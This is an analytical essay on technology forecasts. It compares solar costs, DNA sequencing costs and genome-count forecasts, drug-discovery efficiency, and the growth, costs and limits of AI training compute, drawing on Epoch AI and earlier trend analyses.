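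Solar farms in the same region all produce most of their electricity around midday, so as their number grows, they push down the price in the hours when they sell most. In Germany, wholesale prices fell below zero for 457 hours in 2024, often on sunny days. Suppose that electricity sells for $50 per megawatt-hour on average, but solar farms receive only $30. To make up for that 40% loss, the cost of solar electricity would also have to fall by 40%, which requires about 2.3 doublings of all the solar electricity generated so far. At the pace of 2020–2024, that would take more than six years.

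This bottleneck has little effect while solar supplies a small share of electricity, so it is hard to predict from past growth. Farmer and Lafond warned that solar would need new supporting technologies once it became a major source of energy.

Batteries can store midday electricity for the evening, and their cost has also fallen by about 10% a year. Way and colleagues cite a study of 42 countries that found solar and wind, in the right mix, could meet 72–91% of electricity demand without storage or surplus generation. With three hours of storage, they could meet at least 80% in all but one country. The study assumed perfect transmission within each country, so it does not account for congested power lines.

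Grid connections may be harder to speed up. The IEA estimated in 2023 that about 1,500 GW of renewable projects at an advanced stage of development were waiting to connect, roughly 2.5 times the solar capacity installed in 2024. Way and colleagues found no detailed cost history for grids, so they assumed that the cost per unit of grid would stay constant. They estimated that grid spending in 2050 would be $670 billion in the Fast Transition and $530 billion in No Transition. In their model, which assumes that the grid is built on time, cheaper energy more than covers the difference, and the whole energy system costs $5.9 trillion that year, compared with $6.3 trillion in No Transition.

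## DNA sequencing and the number of genomes sequenced

The number of genomes sequenced each year is a product of the same form as the amount of solar power installed:

genomes sequenced = money spent ÷ cost per genome.

A genome is all of an organism's DNA. A human genome is about three billion bases long, and bases are the chemical units that carry the sequence. Because sequencing machines read short fragments and make mistakes, laboratories usually read each position about 30 times. Cheaper tests cover less of the genome. Exome sequencing reads only the parts that code for proteins, and genotyping checks several hundred thousand positions chosen in advance.

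The cost of sequencing a whole genome has fallen far faster than the cost of solar panels. Between about 2010 and 2017, several forecasters expected the number of genomes sequenced to grow about as fast as the cost was falling, and most of their forecasts were much too high.

### The cost record

Since 2001, the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has tracked costs at the sequencing centres it funds. The rounded figures below come from *The Evolving Global Landscape of Genomic Initiatives* (House, Gaentzsch and Rickwood, 2025), which relies largely on NHGRI's data. The dates are approximate.

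| Period | Cost at start | Cost at end | Total fall | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2006 | $95 million | $14 million | 6.8× | 1.5× |
| 2006–2008 | $14 million | $1.5 million | 9.3× | 3.1× |
| 2008–2016 | $1.5 million | $1,500 | 1,000× | 2.4× |
| 2016–2022 | $1,500 | $500 | 3× | 1.2× |

Until 2007 the cost of sequencing fell about as fast as Moore's law would predict, 1.4× a year. NHGRI dates the steep fall to January 2008, when its centres switched from the older Sanger method to second-generation machines, which read huge numbers of short fragments at once. Short fragments are harder to piece together, so the centres had to read each position 30 times instead of six. The cost per base therefore fell about five times further than the cost per genome.

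Extrapolation would have given poor forecasts both before and after this change. Extending the 2001–2006 trend to 2022 gives about $30,000 per genome, 60 times the actual cost. Extending the 2008–2016 trend gives about $8, a sixtieth of the actual cost.

NHGRI's cost figures include labour, chemicals, machines and initial data processing. They leave out quality checks, finding where a person's DNA differs from the reference sequence, and working out what those differences mean, all of which a doctor who orders a genome needs.

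The official series on sequencing costs ends in 2022, and Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing* had no newer data as of November 2026. Later figures are companies' own prices. Illumina, the largest maker of sequencing machines, advertises a $200 genome at list price in *Access to Genomics*. Its rival Ultima Genomics appeared in 2022 claiming a $100 genome, according to the biotechnology news outlet GEN. Ultima later cut this to $80 (Ultima Genomics, 2025) and then to $60 (Ultima Genomics, 2026).

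These prices cover only part of the work. The University of Minnesota Genomics Center, which runs Ultima's machine, puts the cost of the sequencing chemicals for one genome at $60. It charges outside customers $3,688 for a full run of 10 to 12 billion reads, enough for 33 to 40 human genomes, or roughly $90 to $110 each. Human Longevity (2026), a company co-founded by the geneticist Craig Venter, sells a clinical-grade genome to the public for $599. If the chemicals account for $60 of that, halving their cost again would lower the retail price by only 5%.

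### Forecasts of how many people would be sequenced

The software company GenomeQuest forecast around 2010 that the world would sequence at least 25 million genomes between 2015 and 2020. Vence (2012), in *Genomics and the State of Science Clarity*, reported that the cardiologist Eric Topol expected one million by 2013 and five million by 2014. Vence also reported the National Human Genome Research Institute's estimate that projects funded by the US National Institutes of Health would have produced 68,000 human genomes by the end of 2012. Only about 18,000 of those were whole genomes.

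In 2014, Illumina's president, Francis de Souza, said that researchers had sequenced about 228,000 human genomes and that the total would double about every 12 months, reaching 1.6 million by 2017 (MIT Technology Review's *EmTech*, 2014). If the total had kept doubling every year, it would have reached about 470 million in 2025. Venter forecast five million genomes by 2020.

The best-known forecast came from Zachary Stephens and colleagues, who estimated in 2015 that between 100 million and two billion people could have their genomes sequenced by 2025. They thought a quarter of the population in rich countries, and half that share in poorer ones, might be sequenced, a pattern similar to the spread of internet access. Those shares come to about 1.2 billion people, which is below their upper estimate.

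Birney, Vamathevan and Goodhand, in *Genomics in healthcare* (2017), estimated that over 60 million patients would be sequenced by 2025. The estimate counted only patients and came from what they called a "crude model", based on each country's readiness for genomics and the likely spread of sequencing in cancer care. Birney gave the same figure in an interview two years later, reported in Nicolaus's *National Genomic Data Initiatives* (2019).

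### How many genomes there are

Nobody has a full count of human genomes sequenced. House and colleagues keep a database of 257 sequencing programmes, but they warn that it may count some people twice and that it has gaps because many private companies publish no numbers. Totals also tend to combine different tests. IQVIA, where House and colleagues work, counted 38 million genomes "analyzed" by early 2020 and expected 52 million by 2025, but this included genotyping.

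That forecast of about 6.5% growth a year seems to have been close. Programmes that reported their size in both 2020 and 2025 added 14.6 million people, which would bring the total to almost 53 million. But this total doesn't show how many whole genomes have been sequenced, because some of the largest programmes use other methods. The drug company Regeneron has sequenced two million exomes, and Britain's Our Future Health, with about 650,000 participants in 2025, uses genotyping.

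The table lists large programmes for which a number of whole genomes is available.

| Programme | Whole genomes | Date |
|---|---|---|
| All of Us, United States | 535,000 | June 2026 |
| UK Biobank | about 500,000 | by 2025 |
| Alliance for Genomic Discovery, United States | 250,000 | March 2025 |
| 100,000 Genomes Project, United Kingdom | 100,000 | late 2018 |

Four sources report figures that add up to about 1.4 million whole genomes: The Next Web's *NIH unveils the world's largest genomics-and-health database* (2026), Carss, Wheeler and colleagues' *Whole genome sequencing of half-a-million UK biobank participants*, VUMC News' *Alliance for Genomic Discovery completes 250,000 whole genomes to accelerate drug discovery* (2025) and Nicolaus. The Emirati Genome Programme has 802,000 participants and mainly collects whole genomes, so including all of them would bring the total to about 2.2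 million. This is a minimum, because it leaves out most hospital patients and customers of private companies.

A higher estimate comes from Illumina, which reported that laboratories sequenced over ten human genomes a minute on its equipment in 2025, or about 5.3 million a year. If the total grew at a constant rate from 228,000 in 2014, and the number added in 2025 matched that figure, it grew by about 47% a year and reached roughly 16 million in 2025. This could be too low because it leaves out other makers' machines. As a count of people, though, it is more likely to be too high, because Illumina may be counting the amount of data rather than the number of people, and hospitals often sequence a cancer patient's tumour and healthy tissue separately.

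| Forecast | Genomes forecast | Generous estimate for that year | Too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topol, 2014 | 5 million | 0.23 million | 22× |
| Illumina, 2017 | 1.6 million | 0.7 million | 2× |
| Venter, 2020 | 5 million | 2.3 million | 2× |
| GenomeQuest, 2020 | 25 million or more | 2.3 million | at least 11× |
| Birney and colleagues, 2025 | 60 million patients | 16 million | 4× |
| Stephens and colleagues, 2025 (low) | 100 million | 16 million | 6× |
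| Stephens and colleagues, 2025 (high) | 2 billion | 16 million | 120× |

The forecasts by Illumina and Venter may have been roughly right, given how uncertain the estimates are, but the others were clearly too high. If the true total for 2025 is closer to the 2.2 million in the large programmes, even the low figure from Stephens and colleagues was about 45 times too high. Birney and colleagues' error is also larger than it looks, because the estimate of 16 million includes research volunteers.

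Consumer tests could soon raise the number of genomes sequenced without adding much data. MyHeritage, a genealogy company, has switched to whole genome sequencing for more than a million tests a year. It reads each position only twice on average, so a million of its tests contain as much sequence data as about 67,000 genomes read 30 times.

### Forecasts of the amount of sequence data

Stephens and colleagues also forecast the number of bases read each year. They estimated that the world's sequencing machines could read 35 petabases a year in 2015 (a petabase is 10¹⁵ bases), and that output had doubled every seven months over the previous decade. They projected growth with doubling times of seven months, 12 months (Illumina's estimate) and 18 months (Moore's law). The table shows all three projections over ten years. An exabase is 1,000 petabases and a zettabase is 1,000 exabases. A genome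 read 30 times takes about 100 billion bases.

| Doubling time | Growth in ten years | Output in 2025 | Equivalent in genomes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 145,000× | 5 zettabases | 50 billion |
| 12 months | 1,024× | 36 exabases | 360 million |
| 18 months | 102× | 3.6 exabases | 36 million |
| Illumina's machines, 2025 | about 15× | about 0.5 exabases | 5.3 million |

The paper's headline figure for the fastest case was one zettabase a year, but the growth rate in that case implies five. Five zettabases would be enough to sequence everyone on Earth six times a year, so output could not have kept doubling every seven months for the whole decade. Stephens and colleagues described their slowest case as conservative, but it was still about seven times the output of Illumina's machines. If Illumina's figure is a fair guide to the total, output actually doubled about every two and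 a half years.

Public archives have grown more slowly still. Most funders and journals require researchers to deposit their data in the Sequence Read Archive, which American, European and Japanese institutions run together. Jeff Kaufman's *Growth of Publicly Available Genetic Sequencing Data* (2023) added up the archive's monthly releases and found that it had grown by a steady 12 petabases (1.2 × 10¹⁶ bases) a year over the previous five years. That is equivalent to about 120,000 human genomes a year, although the archive also holds data from microbes, plants and animals.

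*Efficient and accurate search in petabase-scale sequence repositories* reports that deposits have slowed, but that the total in the European archive still doubles about every 45 months. The archive held 67 petabases of public data in January 2025. Adding 12 petabases a year to that means annual growth of about 18%, close to the 20% implied by a 45-month doubling time.

Much of the growth in human sequencing doesn't appear in public data, so the flat archive doesn't mean that sequencing as a whole stopped growing. All of Us, for example, lets only registered researchers use its genomes, on its own computers, to protect the volunteers' privacy. But the cost per base was still falling during those five years, so research groups were probably spending less each year on the sequence they made public.

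### Why spending did not keep up

The error in these forecasts came mostly from the spending factor. Illumina's machines produced more than 90% of all DNA data in 2014, so its revenue is a rough measure of world spending. The company sold $1.4 billion of equipment, chemicals and tests in 2013, about 25% more than the year before. Illumina (2025) reported revenue of $1.08 billion for the third quarter of 2025, the same as a year earlier and equivalent to about $4.3 billion a year. Spending therefore roughly tripled in 12 years. Growth of 25% a year would have taken it to $20 billion.

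Illumina's price for a genome fell fivefold over about the same period, from $1,000 to $200. Together with the threefold rise in spending, that gives 15 times as much sequencing, which matches the growth in data. The match is partly luck, because the revenue includes other products and the dates differ slightly. With the same fall in cost, the forecast that output would double every 12 months for a decade would have required 200 times as much spending, or about $290 billion a year. The forecast of doubling every seven months would have required $40 trillion a year, about a third of the world's economic output. Illumina estimated in 2014 that the total possible market for this kind of DNA testing was about $20 billion a year.

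In 2014, de Souza doubted that the price would fall another tenfold and said that the bottleneck was no longer cost but "going from a sample to an answer". He was wrong about the price of chemicals, which has since fallen more than tenfold at Ultima, but right about the bottleneck. The cost of interpretation was already a standing joke. In slides from around 2013, the science writer Kevin Davies quoted a warning that a $1,000 genome might come with a $1 million interpretation.

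Interpretation is hard because every genome differs from the reference genome in millions of places, and nobody knows what most of the differences do. Many doctors are also unprepared for the results. House and colleagues cite surveys on using genetic tests to choose medicines. In these surveys, 98% of physicians thought the tests could help predict how patients would respond, but only 10% felt they had enough knowledge and resources.

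The value of a genome also varies greatly between people. About one in four participants with rare diseases in the 100,000 Genomes Project received a diagnosis for the first time. Healthy people usually learn much less. Most people need to be sequenced only once, so falling prices have less room to increase demand than in computing. Cancer is the main exception, because tumours change and doctors may sequence them repeatedly.

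Spending on sequencing has shifted towards clinical use. Illumina (2026) reported that its 2025 sales of sequencing consumables outside China grew 12% for clinical use and fell 7% for research and other uses. Clinical growth depends on insurers and health systems agreeing to pay, and getting that agreement takes longer than building a faster machine.

Research programmes depend on public budgets. According to Nicolaus, more than a dozen governments had invested over $4 billion in national genomic medicine programmes by 2019. France aimed for 235,000 genomes a year by 2020, and the United Kingdom hoped for five million genomes within five years. House and colleagues found that in 2025, programmes that publish both a target and a current size had reached 54% of their targets on average. All of Us, which Congress and the NIH have supported since 2016, has yet to reach its goal of one million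 volunteers, and its budget has fallen by 72% since 2023.

Programmes also need people's consent. All of Us had gathered 175,000 participants by February 2019 and released data on 747,000 in June 2026. The Alliance for Genomic Discovery sequenced 250,000 genomes in just over two years, while similar programmes took three to five years for 100,000. It was faster because it used DNA that Vanderbilt University Medical Center had already collected from patients, which suggests that the machines did not hold the others back. House and colleagues think that public distrust could make recruitment harder, and point to the bankruptcy of the genetic testing company 23andMe, which held data on 15 million people.

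### What two billion genomes would have cost

A rough budget would have shown how much spending the upper forecast required. Two billion genomes would cost $1 trillion at the $500 per genome that NHGRI's data give for 2022. Spread over ten years, that is $100 billion a year, about 23 times Illumina's 2025 revenue. The total would be $400 billion at Illumina's $200 per genome and $1.2 trillion at Human Longevity's retail price. The chemicals alone would cost $120 billion at $60 per genome.

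Stephens and colleagues wrote that the cost of sequencing a genome would have to fall from $1,000 by at least another factor of 10 to 100 before hundreds of millions or billions of people could be sequenced. But they did not say who would pay at the lower price. At $100 each, two billion genomes would still cost $200 billion, or 50 times what governments had invested in their national programmes by 2019.

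The lower forecast of 100 million genomes was more plausible, but meeting it would still be expensive. At $500 each, the genomes would cost $50 billion, nearly 12 times Illumina's total 2025 revenue, which also includes other kinds of sequencing.

### Drug discovery

Pharmaceutical companies were among the first to buy cheap sequencing, and their record is the best-known case of efficiency gains that did not carry through to the final product. In *Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency*, Jack Scannell and colleagues (2012) found that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, a total fall of about 80-fold. They called this "Eroom's law", from "Moore" spelled backwards.

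Individual steps in drug discovery had become far more efficient over the same decades. Scannell and colleagues noted that a chemist in the 1990s could make about 800 times as many candidate molecules a year as one in the early 1980s. Testing a molecule against a protein had become about ten times cheaper since the mid-1990s, and DNA sequencing had become over a billion times faster since the 1970s. A forecaster who multiplied these gains would have expected an enormous rise in new drugs per dollar.

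The multiplication fails partly because of how the costs are divided. If finding a candidate molecule takes a third of a drug's budget and testing it in people takes the rest, making the first step free would raise the number of drugs per dollar by only half. The gain would be smaller if the extra candidates were more likely to fail in trials, since failed trials are the largest expense.

Scannell and colleagues proposed four main causes:

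- **Better existing drugs.** A new medicine has to improve on every earlier one, including those that have lost their patents and become very cheap. Scannell and colleagues compared this to a music industry in which every new song had to be better than the Beatles.
- **Stricter regulators.** Each safety scandal leads regulators to demand more evidence, and they rarely relax the rules afterwards.
- **Too much spending.** Companies that earned high returns in the past added staff and projects, which raised costs without producing more drugs.
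- **Too much faith in screening.** Companies moved from testing substances in animals and patients to testing huge numbers of molecules against single proteins, which may be a worse guide to what works in a sick person.

Others argue that researchers have already found the easiest drugs. Scannell and colleagues gave this explanation less weight than competition from existing medicines. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because, under either one, each new drug would cost more than the last.

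In a later paper, Scannell and Jim Bosley (2016) modelled drug discovery as a search for rare good candidates using an imperfect test. They found that the test's quality mattered much more than the number of candidates tested. Raising the correlation between the test's results and the results in patients by 0.1 could help as much as testing ten or even 100 times as many molecules. If so, companies could have screened molecules much faster and still found fewer drugs, because the tests they gave up were better at predicting what would work.

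Human genetics may help with this problem. House and colleagues cite research showing that drug candidates supported by human genetic data are 63% more likely to win approval. If one candidate in ten normally succeeds, that would raise the rate to about one in six. The decline in drugs per dollar seems to have stopped around 2010. Cheaper sequencing is one possible reason. Another is companies' shift to rare diseases and cancers, for which regulators often accept smaller trials.

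## Forecasts of the computing power used to train AI

The genome forecasts failed mainly because spending grew far more slowly than they required. Forecasters of training compute, the number of FLOPs used to train an AI model, have made the same mistake, although spending on AI did grow fast enough to supply most of the increase. Training compute is a product of three factors:

training compute = money spent on chips × FLOP per second per dollar × length of the training run.

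If a dollar buys 30 billion FLOP per second, $100 million of chips running at full speed for 90 days perform about 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Real runs achieve perhaps a third of that, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Many analysts combine spending on chips and the length of the run into one factor, the cost of the run, which counts only the share of the chips' price that the run uses up. A run that lasts twice as long on the same chips then costs twice as much.

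### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling

*AI and compute* (OpenAI, 2018) estimated the computing used to train well-known AI programs, from AlexNet, which recognised objects in photographs in 2012, to AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the board game Go. The researchers counted additions and multiplications directly where a paper gave enough detail. Otherwise, they multiplied the number of chips by their speed, the training time and an assumed utilisation, usually a third. For AlexNet, the two methods gave 4.7 × 10¹⁷ and 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The computing used in the largest training run had grown more than 300,000-fold, and a line fitted to the estimates gave a doubling time of 3.4 months.

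At that rate, 11.5 times a year, computing power would double 17.6 times in five years, growing about 200,000-fold. At 4.5 times a year, close to the growth that followed, it would grow about 1,800-fold. The 2.6-fold difference between the yearly rates becomes a 110-fold difference after five years.

OpenAI credited most of the growth to researchers who found ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. It expected cost to end the trend eventually but thought there was room for much more growth, because the largest runs used hardware worth a few million dollars while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, told a congressional hearing that the company expected the trend to last another five years (Carey, 2018, *Interpreting AI compute trends*).

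People usually took the trend as a sign that very capable AI was closer than they had thought. Garfinkel argued in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* that the data could support the opposite conclusion. If progress since 2012 had needed 300,000 times as much computing, each advance had required more computing than people realised, and computing use could not keep growing that fast.

### Forecasts that the money would run out

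Carey calculated how long anyone could afford the trend. He put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million and assumed that computing would get ten times cheaper every 4 to 12 years. The cost of the largest run would then rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He capped a company's budget for one run at $20 billion, roughly what Amazon or Google spent on research in a year, and a government's at $200 billion, or 1% of US GDP, the share that the Manhattan Project took at its peak. Specialised chips that made computing another 1,000 times cheaper would add three to four years. Carey concluded that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 years. (He inverted a rate in one step, which makes his dates up to half a year too late.)

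Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, estimated the cost of the trend in training compute at Google's cloud rates, about $450 for 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. If the trend had continued, the largest training run at the end of 2021 would have cost more than $450 million. They compared the projected costs of later runs with those of famous science projects.

| Limit | Forecaster | When the trend would reach it |
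|---|---|---|
| $3.5 billion, cost of the National Ignition Facility | Lohn and Musser | October 2022 |
| $20 billion, one company's research budget | Carey | Spring 2022 to early 2023 |
| $13.25 billion, cost of finding the Higgs boson | Lohn and Musser | May 2023 |
| $200 billion, 1% of US GDP | Carey | Mid-2023 to mid-2024 |
| $450 billion, a year of the Apollo programme at today's GDP | Lohn and Musser | October 2024 |
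| Every AI chip in the world's data centres for three years | Lohn and Musser | December 2025 |
| US GDP | Lohn and Musser | June 2026 to May 2027 |

The exact limits hardly matter at this growth rate. Lohn and Musser put Apollo's yearly cost at 2.2% of GDP, while Carey put it at about 0.5%, but a fourfold difference in budget changes the date when the limit is reached by only seven months. Each halving of the price of computing delays that date by only 3.4 months, the time it takes for the computing power used in training to double.

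Lohn and Musser expected the trend to break within two to three years and thought it might already have broken. Besides cost and chip supply, they cited communication between chips as a third limit. The largest models no longer fitted on one chip, so thousands of chips had to exchange results constantly, which could slow training severely.

### Where the trend broke

The table compares the largest training runs with Lohn and Musser's version of OpenAI's line and with growth of 4.5 times a year starting from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The estimates of actual training compute come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks trends in AI.

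| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Doubling every 3.4 months | Trend too high by | 4.5× a year from GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 6× | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 × 10²⁷ | 90× | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁸ | 220× | 7 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁹ | 1,000× | 7 × 10²⁶ |

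Brockman's five-year forecast was therefore about 90 times too high by the time OpenAI released GPT-4. A training run on the trend line in July 2025 would have cost about $2.8 trillion at Lohn and Musser's prices. Training xAI's Grok 4 would have cost about $2.6 billion at the same prices. It probably cost less than that, because chips had become cheaper.

The trend stopped holding around the time OpenAI published it, long before anyone reached Carey's limits. A 2021 forum post, *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, counted less than one doubling in the computing power of the largest training run between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten in the previous three years. Lohn and Musser wrote that the trend had continued more or less uninterrupted until GPT-3. But their figure of a 600,000-fold increase from AlexNet to GPT-3 implies a doubling every 4.8 months, which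 is slower than the trend OpenAI published.

The disagreement comes largely from AlphaGo Zero, which used about 50 times as much computing as Lohn and Musser's line gives for its date. GPT-3, two and a half years later, used only twice as much. Epoch AI left AlphaGo Zero and a sister program out of its main analysis in 2024 because most of their computing went into simulating games. Growth among the ten largest models slowed after about 2018 to 4.2 times a year without the two programs, or 3.3 times with them.

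Epoch suggested, without much confidence, that early experiments were small compared with the computing already available, so researchers could grow them quickly, up to about 10²² FLOP, by using more of the chips they had. Experiments beyond that size needed large purpose-built clusters. If so, the fast trend was a one-time catch-up with existing hardware, and the budget forecasts were based on the wrong limit.

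Carey presented his dates as upper bounds, and nothing since has contradicted them. Lohn and Musser were also right that the trend could not last. They came close on GPT-4. A year before its release, they estimated that a model 100 times the size of GPT-3 would need at least 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about twice what GPT-4 used. They also expected progress to rely much less on buying more computing, but companies kept multiplying the size of their training runs by four or five every year.

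The slower trend has forecast well so far. In 2024, Epoch AI recommended growth of 4 to 5 times a year as the baseline for the near future. Starting from Gemini Ultra, that rate gives 4.5 to 6.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for July 2025, and Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶. A forecast made in 2020 would have been less precise, because the data before GPT-3 supported growth rates from 3.2 to 6.9 times a year. The lowest and highest of those rates give totals for December 2023 that differ 16-fold, though Gemini Ultra's total falls between them.

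### Which factors grew

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, the computing power used to train leading language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020. The cost of a training run has grown by a factor of 3.5 a year, and performance per dollar spent on AI chips has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. Multiplying the last two gives 5.2, close to the measured 5, and spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

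*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that costs had grown more slowly, at 2.4 times a year since 2016. Spending growth may have sped up since then, or the two estimates may cover different models.

The table separates the length of the run from the money spent on chips. Epoch AI found that training time for the largest language models had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. The figure for money spent on chips is the total divided by the other two factors, so it includes their errors, as Moore's "cleverness" factor did.

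| Factor | Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money spent on chips | 2.4× | 0.38 | 54% |
| FLOP per second per dollar | 1.49× | 0.17 | 25% |
| Length of the run | 1.4× | 0.15 | 21% |
| Training compute | 5× | 0.70 | |

An earlier breakdown by Epoch AI counted chips instead of dollars. Since 2018, the number of chips in a training run had grown by a factor of 1.69 a year, training time by 1.53 and the speed of each chip by 1.41. These multiply to 3.6, which is less than the 4.2-fold annual growth in training compute because some models lacked data on one or more factors. In both breakdowns, companies got most of the growth by buying more chips and running them for longer.

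The progress behind the yearly figure for chips was uneven. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen about 30% in 2026, as demand exceeded supply.

### Why runs can't keep getting longer

The length of a run has a limit that a forecaster can calculate. While a company trains a model, chips and training methods keep improving, so a company that waits can start later with better ones. Suppose that the combined improvement is exponential at a rate g, and that the company must finish by a fixed date. A run of length T starts T years before that date, with technology that is worse by a factor of e^(−gT). The useful work done is therefore proportional to

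T × e^(−gT),

which is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI estimated that algorithms improve 3 times a year and chips 1.35 times, or 4.05 times together. The natural logarithm of 4.05 is 1.4, so the best length is 1/1.4 of a year, or 8.6 months.

Epoch expects the largest runs to reach this length around May 2027, with a 90% range from August 2025 to September 2029. If the other two factors kept growing at the same pace, training compute would then grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. After three years, it would be 2.7 times lower than the trend. Companies could make up the difference by buying chips faster, but more of the growth would then depend on spending.

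### Company spending and the capacity to run agents

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter, equivalent to almost $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. Its spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. These totals include research and serving customers, so they don't directly measure spending on training runs. Still, companies can spend more than Carey assumed, since Anthropic's yearly rate is twice his limit for a private training run.

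The computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI found hints of a further slowdown, but they were not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia starts selling its Rubin chips.

Raw computing capacity also understates what the chips can do for some uses. Epoch AI estimated that the capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of raw capacity could support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Running agents depends heavily on memory as well as arithmetic, so a forecast that counts only FLOP would miss much of this gain.

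### Power, chips and data to 2030

In a 2024 study of scaling to 2030, Epoch AI considered four limits: power, chip manufacturing, data and a "latency wall", the delays in training that adding chips can't remove. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would be feasible by the end of the decade. Training compute that grows 4 times a year from GPT-4's level would reach that size in late 2029.

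A nine-month run of this size would need about 8 million Nvidia H100 chips, which are widely used for AI, at full speed, or 25 million at the one-third utilisation that OpenAI assumed in 2018. Each H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If that total kept growing 2.5-fold a year, 25 million chips would be about 3% of it by the end of 2029, so chip supply would not prevent the run unless growth stalled.

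Power is a tighter limit. OpenAI's data centres held the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025 and could draw 1.9 gigawatts. At that ratio, the equivalent of 25 million H100s would need 28 gigawatts, more than the average draw of all US data centres in 2024. Newer chips do more computing per gigawatt. OpenAI's power capacity tripled each year while its computing quadrupled, an efficiency gain of a third a year. Four more years of that would cut the requirement to about 9 gigawatts.

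Companies plan to have nine gigawatts of capacity, though not yet at one site. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027 across all its data centres. The largest AI data centres are now approaching one gigawatt, and building one that size takes about two years. Each gigawatt needs about $38 billion of investment, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, so nine would cost about $340 billion. Epoch AI's 2025 update, *AI in 2030*, similarly forecasts that the largest models of 2030 will need hundreds of billions of dollars and about 1,000 times as much computing as those of 2025.

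The limits tighten after 2030, when a single training run could need more electricity than the largest power stations generate, according to Epoch AI's work on power for training. Epoch AI identifies computing growth as the main source of uncertainty about training's power use in that period.

Data may run short sooner. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, predicts that natural text will run out around 2027–2029, about when spending stops growing. It forecasts that training compute will then grow 3 to 4 times more slowly, at about 0.2 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.7. That is close to the 0.17 that comes from cheaper chips alone, so the forecast is in effect that two of the three factors will stop growing.

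### Spending needs other people's money

Engineers can make chips cheaper or training runs longer, but spending grows only if customers, lenders and shareholders provide the money. If spending stopped growing and runs reached their maximum length, training compute would grow 1.49 times a year. It would increase 3.3-fold in three years, compared with 125-fold on the current trend, and would take about 12 years to increase 125-fold.

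The leading companies have so far avoided part of this constraint by taking a larger share of the world's computing. OpenAI used about 10–15% of it at the end of 2025, and the five developers with the most computing together probably used less than half. In an example from Epoch AI, two companies start with a combined 20% and quadruple their computing each year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the world total.

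The world total of computing power depends on capital spending. The five largest builders of data centres (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) have been raising theirs by about 70% a year. Multiplying this 1.7-fold growth by the 1.49-fold gain in performance per dollar gives 2.5, the measured growth in new computing. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' spending at nearly $700 billion for 2026, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) forecast more than $1 trillion in 2027.

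Once the leading companies could no longer gain share, growing their computing fourfold each year would require capital spending to more than double each year. Spending that doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027 would reach $8 trillion in 2030, roughly 7% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks this is possible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. If spending grew 70% a year instead, it would still reach about $5 trillion.

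Revenue has grown fast enough to encourage investors. Epoch AI (2026) put the combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. But the largest builders' capital spending was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, so further growth increasingly needs outside money.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces how Anthropic raised money for computing power. In November 2025, with less than $9 billion in yearly revenue, the company announced plans to invest $50 billion in data centres and chips. Lenders have since committed nearly that much. About $34.5 billion pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's chips, and $15.2 billion pays for five data centres. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if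 Anthropic stopped paying, and Google gave similar support for the data centres' rent. The largest supported part of the chip debt pays 5.75% interest, while the unsupported part, which is also repaid last, pays 8.5%.

Epoch concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. Broadcom and its partners plan to use the same arrangement for more than 20 gigawatts through 2028. This evidence comes from a period of rapid revenue growth, when the labs' income, the lenders' confidence and the suppliers' credit were all strong. A loss of confidence in AI could weaken all three at once.

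Heavy spending can put investors off. In April 2026, Axios reported, citing Bloomberg, that OpenAI's spending on computing had reduced demand for its shares, while Anthropic had shown more discipline. A month later, Epoch AI warned that rapid growth in capital spending on AI was not guaranteed after 2026.

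## Biological Anchors and later AI timeline forecasts

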